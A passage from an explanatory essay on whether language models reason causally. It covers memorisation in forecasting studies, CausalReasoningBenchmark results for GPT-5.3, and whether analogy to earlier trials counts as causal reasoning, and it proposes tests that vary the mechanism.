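| Groups to compare | 0.535 | 0.726 |
| Control variables | 0.652 | 0.942 |
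| Outcome variable | 0.658 | 0.924 |
| Direction and mechanism | 0.517 | 0.780 |

The paper suggests that GPT-5.1 had memorised material from the older studies. That is plausible for the control variables, which are hard to guess so exactly. But a model that had memorised a study would probably remember its method too, and the score for identifying methods hardly changed. The two sets of studies also differ in other ways. For instance, 57% of the 2025 studies use difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between groups, against 36% of the older ones. Publication dates also rule out memorisation less reliably than Vivalt's control, because a study published in 2025 may have circulated as a draft for years.

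A single score for a causal estimate can hide where a model went wrong. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, February 2026) therefore separates identification (choosing a research design that could reveal the effect) from estimation (calculating the effect). Its 174 questions come with real datasets, mostly from political science papers and textbooks. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 could run Python on the data, so it was analysing results rather than predicting them.

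The model named the right strategy for 81% of the questions but got every part of the design right for only 37.9%. Its estimates were better than its design scores suggest, with a median error of 13.5%. On questions that require adjusting for known differences between the groups, it got the full design right only 30% of the time, yet its median error was 4%. A tester who checked only the estimates would have missed most of the design mistakes.

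Not all of the errors were mistakes about causation. In 28 cases, GPT-5.3 called the effect at a cutoff a "local" average effect, as many researchers do, while the answer key had "conditional". Not counting these as errors would raise the 37.9% to at most 54%. In 42 cases, it made the more serious error of leaving out control variables that the design needed.

Another 24 errors came from data on home visits to infants. GPT-5.3 treated the data as a randomised trial, although the description did not mention random assignment. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question caused these errors. Memorisation could also explain them, because the original programme was a randomised trial whose data researchers later altered to test methods for non-random treatment. If GPT-5.3 recognised the programme, it relied on a remembered fact over the description it was given.

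### Is analogy a form of causal reasoning?

A model that forecasts the result of an unpublished trial well can't have recalled that result, but it may have relied on analogy to similar trials. For example, a model that has read reports of 50 trials of text reminders can forecast the next one without reasoning about why reminders work.

People who count this as causal reasoning can point out that the earlier trials are evidence about interventions, not just observations. Using them also requires judging which trials are similar in ways that matter. A trial of vaccination reminders is more like a trial of reminders for dental check-ups than a trial of vaccine safety, even though the two vaccine trials share more words. Researchers make the same kind of judgement when they combine studies. Vivalt also found that forecasts were more accurate for trials with longer descriptions. We would expect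 this if the models used the details of each trial, but those trials may simply have been easier to predict.

Others can reply that similarity of wording is often enough for a good forecast. The small GPT-2 models beat experts without any explicit reasoning, and Bickley warns that a persuasive forecast may reflect "sophisticated pattern-matching" rather than insight into mechanisms. Analogy works best when new trials closely resemble old ones. Vivalt asks what economists gain from research that only modestly changes a model's existing prediction. If most trials are of that kind, a high average score is weak evidence that the model can predict the unusual ones, where a forecast would be most useful.

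Luo and colleagues proposed investigating this by comparing models' forecasts with and without written step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning should help if forecasting is a kind of deduction, but not if it depends on many weak signals from different studies, as they suspect. The result would be informative but not decisive, since a model could also use its written steps to recall more trials.

The working definition of causal reasoning used here suggests a more direct test, which is to change the mechanism and see whether the forecast changes accordingly. Suppose one clinic sends reminders when it has plenty of vaccine, and another sends the same reminders after running out. A forecaster who relied on the average of earlier trials would predict the same rise in vaccinations at both clinics, while one who followed the causal path from reminder to visit to injection would predict a rise only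 at the first. Changing a clinic's name should not change either forecast.

An invented case like this has an obvious answer, so a strong model would probably pass. Real trials that test two treatments separately and together are harder to predict, and they come with measured results. They show whether one treatment blocks or strengthens the other, which can't be worked out from the average effect of each. GPT-4's 47% on interactions is an early result of this type, but the model is now far out of date and may have been trained on reports of the experiments. Repeating the test with current models on unpublished trials would distinguish between the two views better than another high correlation would.
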